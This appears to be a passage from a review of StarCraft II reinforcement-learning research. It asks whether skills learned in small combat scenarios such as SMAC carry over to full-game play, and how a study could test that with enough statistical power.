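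The low scores without earlier training are also partly due to poor settings. When Pantè and colleagues trained MAPPO from scratch with the best known settings for each map, it beat their method on two maps and matched it on the third. Training on other scenarios first can therefore make up for some poor tuning, but these results do not show that it produces better agents than good tuning on the target map.

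### From a fight to the full game

A policy for one SMAC unit would be hard to use in a full game even if it fought perfectly, because it has learned to act on what a single unit sees, against a fixed number of enemies, in battles where losses have no lasting consequences. Samvelyan and colleagues say that SMAC's limits on sight and communication are too restrictive compared with normal play, which is one reason they do not intend it as training for the full game.

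DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recordings of human games, then had it play full games against other versions of itself and agents trained to find its weaknesses. AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league, which is strong evidence that a learning system can become good at combat and economy together. Because it played full games in training, its success isn't evidence that practice in small scenarios contributes to that ability.

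The most direct test would be to train a combat policy in scenarios and install it in an agent that already plays the full game. A modular agent is well suited to this because it has separate parts for separate jobs. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one for the Zerg. It has these modules:

| Module | Job | How it works |
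|---|---|---|
| Worker management | Keep resources coming in | Script |
| Build order | Choose what to produce | Learned, after a scripted opening |
| Tactics | Choose where to send the army | Learned |
| Micromanagement | Control units in a fight | Script |
| Scouting | Find the enemy | Script, with a learned prediction of enemy positions |

The agent won 87% or 94% of its games against the built-in AI at level 5 of 10, depending on whether fog of war was on. Its very simple micromanagement script gathers the army when enemies are near, attacks where most enemies are, and uses a few special abilities. Good decisions about production and army movement were evidently enough to beat this opponent without any learned micromanagement.

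Lee and colleagues leave learned micro to future work and suggest using methods from combat scenarios for it. For their own system, they first trained the tactics module with a script that produced only Roaches, and the build-order module with scripted tactics. They then combined the two and trained each again while keeping the other fixed. A possible difficulty with their suggestion is that a combat module from SMAC would probably need similar adjustment, since it would receive whatever army the build-order module produced.

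*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* describes a hierarchical agent whose top policy chooses every eight seconds between a policy for the base and a policy for battle. Pang and colleagues tried three versions of the battle policy. The simplest sends the army to a fixed series of positions and lets the game handle movement and targeting.

With a mixture of these battle policies, the agent won over 93% of its games against level 7, the hardest built-in opponent that does not cheat. It played on a small map with only Zealots and Stalkers and never founded a second base. Training against easier opponents in the full game helped the agent against harder ones. Pang and colleagues trained the battle policy in full games too, so their result does not show whether practice in small scenarios would have helped it.

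*TStarBots* (2018) describes another agent that learned by playing full games, in which it chose from packaged sequences of orders called macro-actions. After one to two days of training on 3,840 processors and one graphics card, it won more than 90% of its games against levels 1 to 9 and more than 70% against level 10, which cheats.

Training in a simplified game can still be useful preparation for the real one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) reports training an agent first in an abstract model of StarCraft II and then in the real game. The agent reached the same win rate as an earlier method in almost a hundredth of the training time. The abstract model leaves out detail but keeps the link between building an army and using it, whereas SMAC keeps the detail of combat and removes the economy. This may make SMAC a worse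 preparation for full games, but these results don't test that, because none of these systems learned to fight in small scenarios first.

Lee and colleagues' agent would be a good place to test whether combat skills learned in scenarios carry over to the full game. Researchers could keep all the other modules fixed and compare the existing micro script with a policy trained in scenarios and one trained in full games. They should use an opponent that the agent beats about half the time, because an agent that already wins 94% of its games can improve by only six percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,570 games with each version.

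### Do scenario scores predict full-game strength?

A more general test would run many agents in both combat scenarios and full games, and check whether those that do better in the scenarios also win more full games. None of the work on SMAC, SMACv2 or Two-Bridge described above does this. Most SMAC agents cannot play a full game, so researchers would have to start with full-game agents and give them the fixed armies of a scenario.

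The few existing comparisons are too small to show whether skills carry over. Kim and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, and the models' ranking in team skirmishes only partly matched their ranking in full team games. GPT-6 Astra and JEV won full games as a pair but lost almost all their small battles, so their full-game wins did not depend on being able to win those battles.

Some hand-written bots for the first StarCraft have both full-game competition results and scores on Uriarte and Ontañón's scenarios, so the two can be compared. Lee and colleagues name UAlbertaBot as a past competition winner, yet it got the worst possible score in the scenario with the early Zealot attack. That scenario tests strategy more than combat, and the version on the scenario leaderboard may not be the one that won. With four bots, even a perfect match between the scenario and competition rankings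 would happen by chance once in 24 times.

A useful study would need far more agents. If a study of ten independent agents found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be zero. With 30 agents and the same correlation, the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.73. Saved versions of one agent from different points in its training would not count as independent, because training would probably raise both scores.

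The study should also include a task without combat, such as BuildMarines, which Vinyals and colleagues thought was perhaps the mini-game closest to the full game. If BuildMarines scores predicted full-game strength as well as combat scores did, the combat scenarios might be measuring how well an agent had learned in general rather than a skill that matters especially for winning full games.
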